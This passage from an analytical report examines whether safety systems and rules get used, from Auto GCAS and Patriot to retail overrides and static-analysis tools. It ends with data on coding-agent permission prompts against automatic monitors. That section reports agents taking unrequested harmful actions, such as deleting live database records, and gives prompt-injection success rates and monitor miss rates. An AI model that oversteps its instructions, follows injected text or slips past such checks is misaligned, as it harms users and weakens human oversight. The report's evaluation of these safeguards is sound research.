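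*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) evaluates a NASA system for light aircraft on both protection and nuisance. Both measures are needed because a system that never acted would cause no nuisance, while one that acted constantly might prevent every collision.

### Counting the pilots saved

NASA credited Auto GCAS with saving eight pilots in its first four and a half years on the F-16. AFRL later counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved, most recently in July 2020. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in *Auto GCAS*. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that a company executive gave that total as a minimum when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy also plans to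 fit it to its Super Hornet and Growler carrier jets.

Counting a save requires judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgment is fairly easy in the cases of two F-16 pilots described in Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*. Both lost consciousness in 2020, then woke up during the automatic recovery and helped complete it. The Air Force Safety Center said their own actions would have come too late.

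Other cases are less clear. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) reports that the Safety Center counted three saves in the F-22, but Lockheed Martin considered only one of them definite. In one of the disputed cases, a disoriented pilot was descending over the Gulf of Mexico at 9,400 feet per minute when a warning sounded at 1,540 feet. The pilot recovered before the system took over. At that rate the aircraft was about ten seconds from the water, so the pilot might have noticed the danger without the warning. If not, the warning prevented the crash, rather than the automatic recovery.

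The crash record is better evidence than a list of saves, because nobody has to guess what would have happened in each case. An AFRL expert said that Auto GCAS had "essentially solved" ground collisions for the newer Air Force F-16s that carry it. FAA VAIL Project claims that the F-16 had no such accident in the eight years after installation. However, Popular Science mentions that a member of the Thunderbirds, an F-16 display team, died in 2018 after losing consciousness in training. The claim of no accidents may therefore depend on which aircraft and accidents it covers.

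### Thirty years to installation

Getting Auto GCAS onto aircraft took much longer than winning pilots' trust. Development began in 1984, and installation began in September 2014. In 1996 the Air Force ran out of money for the work, and the developers turned to Sweden for support. The decisive push came in 2003, when the Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. An official study then concluded that fighters could not meet that goal without Auto GCAS.

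According to Skoog's 2009 briefing, Auto GCAS could have prevented seven accidents and five deaths that had occurred since the latest project began. Two more F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in late 2014, as installation was beginning. Soon afterwards the system saved a pilot, who wrote that it might have prevented both deaths. In 2021 more than 300 older F-16s with analog flight controls still lacked it.

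This history gives some support to the rival view that institutions can mandate use, because an order from senior leaders got the system onto aircraft. But if the system had pulled up too early, pilots could have switched it off, as they had done with the warnings.

### Winning pilots over

ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) describes "fierce resistance" from pilots. According to Service to America Medals, they didn't want to give up control and feared nuisance alerts, but the first save, soon after installation, changed many minds. In the forecasting experiments described earlier, by contrast, people lost confidence in a model after seeing its mistakes.

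Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted the system. The pilots trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They had also seen it work in testing, and its pull-up resembled the one they had learned in training. Two arrowheads on the cockpit display move together as a takeover approaches, so the pilots could see when one was coming.

In a related survey, Niedober and colleagues asked 15 engineers how much automation they would accept on a ten-level scale. Most chose level seven, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. The team had earlier asked test pilots, and 65% of them chose the same level. Resistance to giving up control was therefore not absolute, at least among people who knew the system well.

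Test pilots know far more about a system than pilots in an ordinary squadron do. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) therefore interviewed Air Force F-16 pilots about how their opinions of the system had developed, what stories they had heard about it and whether it had changed their behavior. The wider research, from 2015 to 2018, included about 500 F-16 pilots and 70 F-22 pilots, according to slides from the National Academies. Researchers worked with engineers to improve the system based on what they learned.

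Surveys and interviews are better at showing what pilots think of Auto GCAS than how often they leave it on, which flight records would show directly. Pilots can also trust the system too much. The design assumes that they fly as they did before they had it, but Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe it will always save them may fly more aggressively, or use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they can get.

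### DCGS-A and Palantir

The evidence that the Army's main intelligence system was hard to use is stronger than the evidence for its proposed replacement. The Distributed Common Ground System–Army (DCGS-A) combines reports, maps and sensor data so that analysts can work out what an enemy is doing. Some units in Afghanistan found it hard to use and asked for software from Palantir, a commercial supplier.

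The Pentagon's operational test office examined a version of DCGS-A in 2012 and judged it not effective, not suitable for operations and not survivable. Survivability includes resistance to cyberattack. The system itself performed badly, so the problem went beyond soldiers' reluctance to use it. The Army then removed the part that handled the most highly classified intelligence and fielded the rest.

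After testing a later version in 2015, the office recommended that the Army give every unit the intensive training the test unit had received. Without it, analysts in the field might get much less out of the software than the test suggested. Here the gap between test performance and realized use came more from training than from trust.

Palantir challenged the Army's plan to have a contractor develop the next version. The Government Accountability Office, which hears contract disputes, rejected the complaint in 2016. The Court of Federal Claims ruled for Palantir later that year, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2018. The courts found that the Army had not properly determined, as the law required, whether a commercial product could meet its needs, but they did not find that Palantir's product was better.

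The Army chose Palantir for part of the system in 2019, after a competition with Raytheon. That decision and the earlier requests from units are evidence that people wanted the product. To show that it led to better intelligence, the Army would have had to give comparable units one system or the other, train them equally, and compare their work. Such a comparison would be hard for outsiders to check because much of the relevant evidence is classified.

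### Patriot crews in 2003

Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, shows what can happen when crews follow automation too readily. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar.

In a 2005 summary of its investigation, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attacks the Army had prepared for, in which crews would have little time to check each target. But in Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. The batteries had millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft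 for a threat, so even a very rare error was likely to happen.

The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. It also found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, and that Patriot units lacked a good shared picture of the airspace. Over-trust was therefore one cause among several. With better information, a crew might have trusted the software just as much and still not shot down the Tornado. The full investigation is classified, so outsiders can't determine how much each cause contributed.

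Measuring how often crews followed Patriot's recommendations would have counted these engagements as successes. Patriot differs from Auto GCAS partly in how much harm a mistake can do. A needless pull-up usually interrupts a flight for a few seconds, whereas a missile fired at a friendly aircraft can kill its crew. Automatic action is much easier to justify when a false alarm does little harm and a person has no time to intervene.

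### Generative AI in the armed forces

The US military's recent figures on generative AI mostly measure access. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that initially offered Google's Gemini for unclassified work. By February 2026 the Pentagon reported more than 1.1 million unique users, over a third of its roughly three million military, civilian and contract staff.

However, a unique user may have logged in once out of curiosity or because a superior encouraged it. The figure doesn't show how many people came back, what they used the tool for or whether they checked its answers. The Pentagon also produced the count itself. Even regular use would be evidence of demand for an AI assistant, not evidence that people followed the rules meant to make it safe.

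Those rules have varied between services. The Air Force introduced an experimental chatbot called NIPRGPT in 2024, and the Army blocked it from its own network in April 2025 over concerns about data security.

There is some evidence that military staff turn to unapproved tools, as employees of civilian firms do. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that Pentagon employees had used work computers to reach the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek for at least two days before the department moved to block it. The report doesn't show how common this was. Blocking a website on work computers doesn't prevent staff from using it on their own phones, where the military can see much less of what they type. Fewer recorded visits after a block could therefore mean that staff had stopped using the tool or that they had moved to devices that are harder to monitor.

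## What happens to decision aids and security rules inside companies?

It is hard to test whether doctors or soldiers are right to overrule a system, because a wrong decision can kill people. Retailers can run this test at less risk by letting employees' overrides take effect in some shops, ignoring them in others, and comparing the profits.

### Are the overrides any good?

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, ran such an experiment with an American car parts retailer. The retailer's software flagged slow-selling products for removal from particular stores, and its buyers could overrule the software to keep a product. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that buyers did so 71.24% of the time. The retailer honored these overrides in some randomly chosen stores and ignored them in the others. Overrides reduced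 profitability by 5.77%.

That average combines very different results for different products. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), an account from Kushwaha's university, reports that the buyers' overrides raised profits by more than 23% for products new to the market. The software had little sales history for these parts, because dealerships handle most repairs while a car is under warranty and an outside retailer makes few early sales. But the buyers could ask the manufacturers, who also supply the dealerships, which parts were selling.

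The overall result was negative because most car parts are not new. If the pattern held, the retailer would do best to honor overrides for new products and ignore them for the rest. The retailer could not have learned this from the 71% override rate alone. The explanation about manufacturers comes from interviews, and the experiment did not test it.

At Zalando, an online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets prices and managers lower about 7% of daily prices. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ranked these price cuts by how their predicted profit margins compared with the algorithm's, then blocked a random selection of cuts from the bottom half. Prices rose by 30% and sales fell by 65%, but profit rose by 237%. The profit increase is probably so large because some of these products would otherwise have lost money.

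A second experiment covered about 650,000 products and blocked every override in the treatment group. Among products whose prices managers had tried to cut, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change detectably. Blocking the better-ranked half of the overrides reduced profit, while blocking the worse-ranked half seemed to raise it, although that increase could be due to chance. As with the car parts, the company could gain more by choosing which overrides to allow than by allowing or blocking all of them.

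Each Zalando experiment lasted about two weeks, which may be too short to judge a price cut. A manager who discounts a coat in March may save the company from storing it until autumn, and that benefit would not show up in two weeks of profits. Three of the four researchers also worked for Zalando.

Sorting overrides at Zalando requires a model that predicts which ones will be bad. A simpler method is to limit the number of overrides. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied 553 workers at a Chinese vending-machine company, where an algorithm decided how much stock each machine should get. Some workers could not change its decisions, some could change them freely, and some could reduce the stock of at most two products per machine.

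When workers could override freely, inventory fell by 1.95%, but sales also fell by 1.19%. When overrides were limited, inventory fell by 1.28% and sales did not fall, because workers made better choices about which products to override. Experienced workers benefited most from the limit.

Limiting overrides doesn't always help. In one of the forecasting experiments described earlier, people who could overrule half of a model's forecasts were no more accurate than people who could overrule none. The vending workers had a tighter limit, and they may also have had information about their machines that the algorithm lacked. A limit would be risky for drug alerts, since a doctor who had used up their overrides might have to accept a dangerous recommendation.

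### Changing the advice or the screen

Warehouse workers at Alibaba sometimes choose larger boxes than the software tells them to use, and the company changed the software's instructions instead of restricting overrides. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from the instructions for only 5.8% of packages, but that doing so slowed them down. The researchers trained a model to predict which orders workers would move to a larger box and changed the instructions for those orders. They then randomly assigned orders to the old software or the new.

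Workers moved 23.8% of the targeted orders to a larger box, down from 29.5%, a relative drop of 19.3%. Packing time for these orders fell by 4.5%. The intervention is a practical version of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's proposal to choose advice that accounts for how closely people are expected to follow it.

The saving in time is better evidence of a benefit than the rise in adherence. Any system can raise adherence by recommending what people were going to do anyway. If the new software recommended the larger box from the start, workers would depart from its instructions less often, even when the smaller box was better. A full accounting would also include the cost of any extra cardboard and shipping space.

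The fashion chain Zara kept its pricing advice to managers the same but changed what they saw alongside it. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines the software, which recommends prices during clearance sales. In a two-country pilot in 2008, it increased clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers' pay depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the software once they had it. In the winter sale of 2010, managers followed 61.0% of the recommendations for countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% for franchise countries.

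Managers often cut a price when the software recommended leaving it alone. Before they had the software, they usually cut prices when stock looked likely to outlast the sale. Their screens still showed when each product would run out, and the later that date was, the more often they departed from the software's advice. But a shop can sometimes earn more by leaving a few items unsold than by cutting prices until everything sells.

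In 2011 Zara added a revenue score to the screen, which showed managers how well they were doing at the software's actual goal. Adherence did not change detectably. A year later Zara added each manager's score from the previous year, and adherence among franchise managers rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own shops. The score apparently meant little to managers until they could compare it with something, as Penda's clinicians could with their peer rankings.

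Zara changed every manager's screen at once, so this was not a randomized experiment. Adherence rose by 15 points among the franchise managers who had followed the least advice and fell by 5 among those who had followed the most. Some of that pattern could be chance, because people with unusually low or high scores tend to move back towards the average. Revenue had also improved by 2013, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much of the gain came from better adherence.

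### Bug finders that developers ignored

Software companies use static analysis tools, which look for mistakes in code without running it. Developers ignored many of the tools' reports, so companies that built these tools learned to count how many bugs developers fix, rather than how many the tools find.

Coverity, which sells a tool for detecting bugs in code, found that customers ignored the tool when more than about 30% of its reports were false alarms. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) says that the company aimed for less than 20% and usually preferred reducing false alarms to finding more bugs. The first few reports mattered most, because people tended to dismiss the whole tool if the first three or so were wrong.

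Coverity also chose not to report some real errors. For years it left out concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. The tool could find them fairly easily, but many users couldn't follow the explanation. Users tend to label a report they don't understand a false alarm, and then they trust the next one less. Coverity judged that this loss of trust would outweigh the benefit of the bugs fixed.

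These lessons come from experience with about 700 customers, not controlled tests. Coverity also had a commercial reason to avoid annoying people during a sales trial. But Google reached similar conclusions with its own employees, who were not potential buyers.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) measures a tool's success by how developers respond to its reports, rather than by the tool's accuracy. It defines an "effective false positive" as any report that a developer sees and does not act on. This includes a correct report that the developer misunderstands, but not a wrong report that leads the developer to improve the code anyway.

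Google adopted this view after several failures with a tool called FindBugs. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes a similar failure with Facebook's own tool, Infer, followed by a striking success.

| How developers received the reports | What they did |
|---|---|
| Google, 2006: a dashboard, updated nightly | Few developers looked at it |
| Google, 2009: a company-wide week of reviewing warnings | Fixed 640 of the 3,954 warnings they reviewed (16%) |
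| Facebook: issues from a nightly scan, assigned to individual developers | Fixed almost none of 20 to 30 |
| Facebook: comments on new code during review | Fixed over 70% |

In Google's 2009 exercise, developers filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings they reviewed, but a large share of the bugs were not important enough to fix.

Facebook used the same analysis to report problems in old code and to comment on changes during code review, and its engineers believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms. Developers told the engineers that a report about old code forced them to drop their current task and remember another one. The report could also reach someone who had never worked on that code. During code review, developers are already thinking about the change, and the person who gets the comment usually wrote the code.

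The jump to 70% probably overstates the effect of timing alone. The first figure rests on 20 to 30 issues, and Facebook did not assign reports to the two methods at random. Infer's nightly scan covered the whole codebase, including code that had been running for some time, while its comments during review covered only newly introduced problems. Bugs that survive in working code often do little harm, so developers had better reasons to leave them alone.

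### How Google made some checks compulsory

Google's developers ignored warnings from the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Google therefore turned some warnings into errors that stop the code from compiling. This seems to support the rival view that institutions can mandate use, at least under strict conditions. At Google, a compulsory check must never stop correct code, and its errors must be easy to understand and fix. Before turning on a check, the team also corrects every existing instance of the mistake in the company's code.

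Checks that can't meet those conditions appear as comments during code review, where Google accepts an effective false-positive rate of up to 10%. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each comment. In early 2018 they clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times. If complaints about a checker go above 10%, the team switches it off until someone improves it. The engineer who set the 10% limit chose it somewhat arbitrarily, though it matches the limit at other companies.

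Sometimes a checker only needs better wording. One Google check caught a mistake in how developers formatted text, and about once a week somebody incorrectly reported that the check was wrong. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message to specify exactly which symbol the function accepted. The check was no better at finding mistakes, but developers now understood it.

### What a fix rate leaves out

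A fix rate covers only the bugs a tool reports. A tool that reported only spelling mistakes might get nearly all of them fixed and prevent very little harm. Facebook therefore also tracks bugs its tools should have caught but missed, using crash records and reports from outside security researchers.

Google's widely used checks were relatively simple, and most examined one piece of code at a time. When Facebook examined bug fixes in 2017, it found that for some serious types of bug, more than half the fixes involved mistakes that spanned several procedures (separate blocks of code). A tool that checked each procedure separately would have missed these mistakes however promptly it reported its findings, so Facebook had a reason to invest in stronger analysis.

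Facebook also accepts more false alarms when a bug could threaten security or privacy. Security engineers can review those reports before passing them on, so product developers don't have to deal with every false alarm and are less likely to start ignoring the reports. At the time of the paper, people acted on more than 80% of the reports from Zoncolan, Facebook's security tool, and it detected 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs.

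Users' needs matter too. Facebook's developers were about to split an Android app's work among several simultaneous processes, so they asked for help with concurrency errors, which Coverity had stopped reporting. The team building a tool to find these errors gave up on proving that code had none and delivered a faster tool with reports that developers could act on.

Counting bugs can also discourage companies from upgrading to a better tool. Bessey and colleagues describe a customer whose staff had fixed about 1,200 of 2,400 reported errors. The company then installed a better version of Coverity's tool, which reported 3,600. The manager was furious because the team now seemed to have gone backwards on the chart. Some customers put off upgrades before important releases, when a stronger tool would have helped them most.

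### Getting around security rules

Employees who break a security rule have a reason to hide it. In a study described in Harvard Business Review in 2022, Clay Posey and Mindy Shoss asked more than 330 remote workers to report on their own compliance every day for two weeks. Two thirds broke a security rule at least once, and on average people did so in about one task in twenty. In 85% of the cases where they knowingly broke a rule, they wanted to do their job better, get something they needed or help a colleague, and in only 3% they wanted to cause harm. The true share of malicious violations could be higher, because people who meant harm would probably not admit it, but the study suggests that most violations come from people trying to do their jobs.

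Better discipline won't fix a rule that gets in the way of the job. In 2015 Ross Koppel, who led the hospital bar-code study, and several colleagues described clinicians who put foam cups over sensors meant to log them out when they walked away. The system registered that someone was still there, so the computers stayed unlocked for anyone to use. Like the copied bar codes, this workaround could look like compliance in the records.

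Full compliance with a rule can also achieve very little. The University of North Carolina used to require password changes every three months. In 2010 Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter studied old passwords from about 7,700 accounts there. When they knew one of a person's earlier passwords and could test guesses on their own computers, they worked out a later one for 41% of the accounts, usually within seconds. Many people had made a small, predictable change, such as increasing a number by one.

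The rule was meant to lock out anyone who had stolen an old password, but for many accounts it did not, even though the university could truthfully have reported that everyone followed it. In 2017 NIST, the American standards institute, advised organizations to stop requiring routine password changes and require a new password only when there was evidence of a breach.

These studies fit the idea of a compliance budget, since people put little effort into rules that seemed to bring them no benefit. They also show that employees who work around a rule may still care about security. In 2014 Iacovos Kirlappos, Simon Parkin and Angela Sasse analyzed 118 interviews at a multinational company and found staff who had replaced unworkable rules with their own precautions. Some of these precautions were weak, but a security team could use them to identify which official rules needed fixing.

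### Unapproved AI tools

"Shadow AI" is the use of AI tools at work without the employer's approval. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned about its hidden risks in September 2026 and cited a figure of 71%, which appears to come from a survey Microsoft published in October 2025. The polling company Censuswide surveyed about 2,000 British employees, and 71% said they had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work.

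That figure doesn't measure how many employees put their companies at risk, because someone who once asked a chatbot to polish a sentence counts the same as someone who pastes in customer records every day. Microsoft also sells an AI assistant to employers, so it benefits if they worry about unapproved ones. The reasons employees gave are more useful. In the same survey, 41% said they chose these tools because they were used to them at home, and 28% said their employer offered no approved alternative.

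Many consultants and vendors argue that banning AI tools just leads employees to hide their use. Surveys can't easily show this, because risky use may be what leads companies to impose bans. Samsung, for example, banned chatbots on company devices in May 2023 after employees had pasted confidential code into ChatGPT. A survey might therefore find more risky use at companies with bans even if the bans didn't cause it.

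People also hide their use of AI for reasons unrelated to bans. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 57% of employees said they hid their use of AI and presented its output as their own work. They may have worried about looking lazy or easy to replace, and lifting a ban would not remove those worries.

The best evidence that bans cause evasion comes from a nationwide block in Italy. At the end of March 2023, the country's privacy regulator ordered restrictions on ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Internet searches and network data also showed that the use of tools for getting around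 blocks rose above the level the researchers would have expected without the ban.

This is much stronger evidence than a survey, because the regulator chose the date for reasons unrelated to how programmers were working that week. It shows that some people evaded the ban. However, the researchers could not follow individual programmers from the block to a workaround, so some may have recovered by using other AI tools or returning to their old methods. A company ban also works differently, because employees can lose their jobs for breaking it but need only a personal phone to evade it.

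A ban can increase hidden use and still reduce total use. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 employees use chatbots, 50 of them openly and 10 in secret. After a ban, 25 people use them, all in secret. Hidden use has more than doubled, but total use has fallen by more than half. The ban raises total risk only if a secret user creates more than about 3.3 times as much risk as an open user, perhaps because the company can't filter what that person types or detect a leak.

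A company could test which is true by randomly giving some departments a ban, others an approved tool, and others both. It would need anonymous surveys as well as network records, because network records miss use on personal phones.

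## Do approval prompts or automatic checks protect users of AI agents better?

A coding agent is a program in which an AI model edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer to complete a task. Most of its actions are harmless, but a wrong one can delete a company's data or publish its passwords. The software can record whether users approve an action, refuse it or turn off approval prompts, so its makers can measure how people use the prompts directly, whereas companies often have to rely on surveys to find out whether employees follow a rule about AI.

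A developer can run an agent in four ways. The agent can ask for approval before each action that might do damage. A second AI model can check the actions instead and block the risky ones. The agent can work in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet. Or it can run with no checks.

In theory, careful human approval protects users best, because the developer knows what they asked for and can stop anything else. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, acknowledges that people who already approve every action carefully may be worse off with Claude Code's automatic check. A sandbox is also safe, but the developer has to configure it for each new capability, and many tasks need access to the internet or the rest of the computer.

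### What people do with the prompts

In March, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 97%. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they do not approve everything. But a developer may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, whereas most commands give them nothing to object to.

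How often users bypass approval prompts is better evidence. By August, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions started with checks off. This second figure is closer to a measure of uptake, because the 62% includes people who bypassed prompts only once, perhaps for a harmless command. It means prompts were on at the start of at most 75% of sessions.

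OpenAI found similar habits among users of its own agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frustrated users switch to a mode with no enforced limits, write rules that let too many commands through, or approve commands they don't fully understand.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One developer they interviewed said that prompts defeat the purpose of a faster tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

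Many developers who review an agent's code carefully still often approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action this way. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that chance could explain. It was higher among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who had not (43%). This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many problems they heard of and how carefully they approved actions.

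People can also supervise an agent without approval prompts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. So some people who stop reading prompts still supervise the agent in other ways. That helps when they can undo a mistake, but reviewing the result comes too late if the agent has already sent out a password.

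### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to measure how often people stop dangerous commands. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automatic check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with habituation.

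Auto mode blocked 137 of the 143 commands that the testers stopped. If both had reviewed every command, the testers would have caught six that auto mode missed, raising the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Another 110 commands would have got past both.

These testers had no code of their own at risk. A developer who could lose a week's work might read more closely, so 13.6% may be too low for real projects. But the testers were probably more alert than usual, because they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. The fall from 17% to 5% might also be partly because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the fastest clickers, who may have been the least careful.

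Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when customers let it run longer, so a replication by outsiders would be useful. Still, real developers would have to stop dangerous commands about six and a half times as often as the testers did to match auto mode. Stakes and bias could explain some of that gap, but probably not all.

### Misses and false alarms

A catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053. In March, Anthropic ran auto mode on 10,000 actions from its employees' real work, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

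Anthropic accepted more missed dangerous actions in auto mode to reduce false alarms. Auto mode first applies a fast filter that blocks when in doubt, then runs a slower review of whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the review cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic wanted to attract people who were running the agent with no checks, and they would be unlikely to tolerate a block on about one in twelve harmless actions. Coverity made a similar choice when it held back some correct bug reports to keep customers' trust.

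At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one needless block. *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck's (2026) account of three companies that use auto mode, reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a business software company, included a block, and treats this as evidence that the check is useful. False alarms alone could produce that rate, so Gusto would have to review the blocked actions to find out how many were dangerous.

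The 17% miss rate comes from 52 cases, of which auto mode missed about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any dangerous action that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

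Miss rates depend heavily on the test:

| What auto mode had to catch | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Real actions that went beyond what the user asked for (March) | 17% |
| Generated attempts to send private data out (March) | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the tester experiment (August) | 11% |
| Attacks written by the safety company Apollo Research, before Anthropic strengthened the check | 12% |
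| Apollo's attacks, afterwards | 7% |

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test, found that an early version missed far more on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Those tasks differ from ordinary use, but someone who gives an agent vague instructions should expect less protection than the table suggests.

OpenAI's automatic check, Auto-review, refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions. It also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The second figure shows that Auto-review rarely blocks requests users would allow, but it is not evidence of safety. If users approve dangerous requests without reading them, a check that matches their decisions will approve those requests too.

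Another test covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with checks off, so the test could show almost no benefit from auto mode. The benefit of a check is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time without Auto-review and 5.8% with it. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. Simon Willison (2026), an independent developer who has long warned about these attacks, wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result.

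### Real sessions

The tester experiment measured clicks. Anthropic looked for evidence of damage in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how much harm the agent did in each session and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

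This comparison is much weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when the agent works on live systems. If many people do this, sessions with manual approval will include more serious accidents even if people review actions well, because those are the sessions in which a serious accident is possible. This explanation probably doesn't account for the whole gap, which appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested, including less serious harm.

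The percentages also don't account for how often each kind of session was flagged. If auto mode sessions were flagged more than 2.6 times as often, serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall, even though it was less common among flagged sessions. Randomly assigning developers to the two modes and counting harm across all their sessions would avoid both problems.

### Catch rate times use

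The tester experiment gives a catch rate for sessions with a check on, and Anthropic's usage figures show roughly what share of sessions have one on. The table below multiplies the two. It assumes that dangerous actions are spread evenly across sessions, that sessions that start unchecked stay unchecked, that nothing stops a dangerous action in those sessions, and that catch rates from tests hold in real work. None of these assumptions is quite true, so the results are illustrations rather than estimates.

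| Arrangement | Caught when on | Sessions with it on | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, with a reviewer who never misses | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Prompts, with reviewers like the testers | 13.6% | 75% | 10% |
| Automatic check in every session | 89% | 100% | 89% |
| Automatic check, off as often as prompts were | 89% | 75% | 67% |
| The same, with the 17% miss rate from March | 83% | 75% | 62% |

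Automatic checks protect users far better than ordinary reviewers do. A check that was on in every session would need to catch only about 10% of dangerous actions to match them. To beat a perfect reviewer, a check that catches 89% of dangerous actions has to be on in more than 84% of sessions, and one that catches 83% has to be on in more than 90%.

Auto mode has a good chance of reaching those levels because it interrupts people less and, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, is now the default for new sessions in its terminal and code-editor versions. But the figure of 25% of sessions without checks dates from before that change, and the share of people who still turn off all checks could have risen or fallen since.

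The most important assumption is that danger is spread evenly across sessions. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, advises people to skip permission checks only in isolated environments. If everyone followed that advice, the unchecked quarter of sessions would contain little of the danger, and a perfect reviewer of the other sessions would stop nearly all of it. If people mostly turn off checks for long jobs left running overnight, the unchecked quarter could contain more than a quarter of the danger. As with seat belts, the useful figure is the share of potential harm that the measure covers.

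### Would better prompts close the gap?

The testers may have done badly because a conventional prompt shows only the next step, so a reviewer may not realize that the step breaks a restriction the user set earlier. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. They approved 55% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24% with a prompt that repeated the user's original instructions and explained what the action would lead to.

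Most of that improvement came from giving people more information. A plain chronological log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 33%, and the difference between the log and the clearest prompt could be due to chance. The clearest prompt also took longer, at 33 seconds for a typical decision compared with 16. At that rate, a developer who gets 100 prompts a day would spend 55 minutes reading them.

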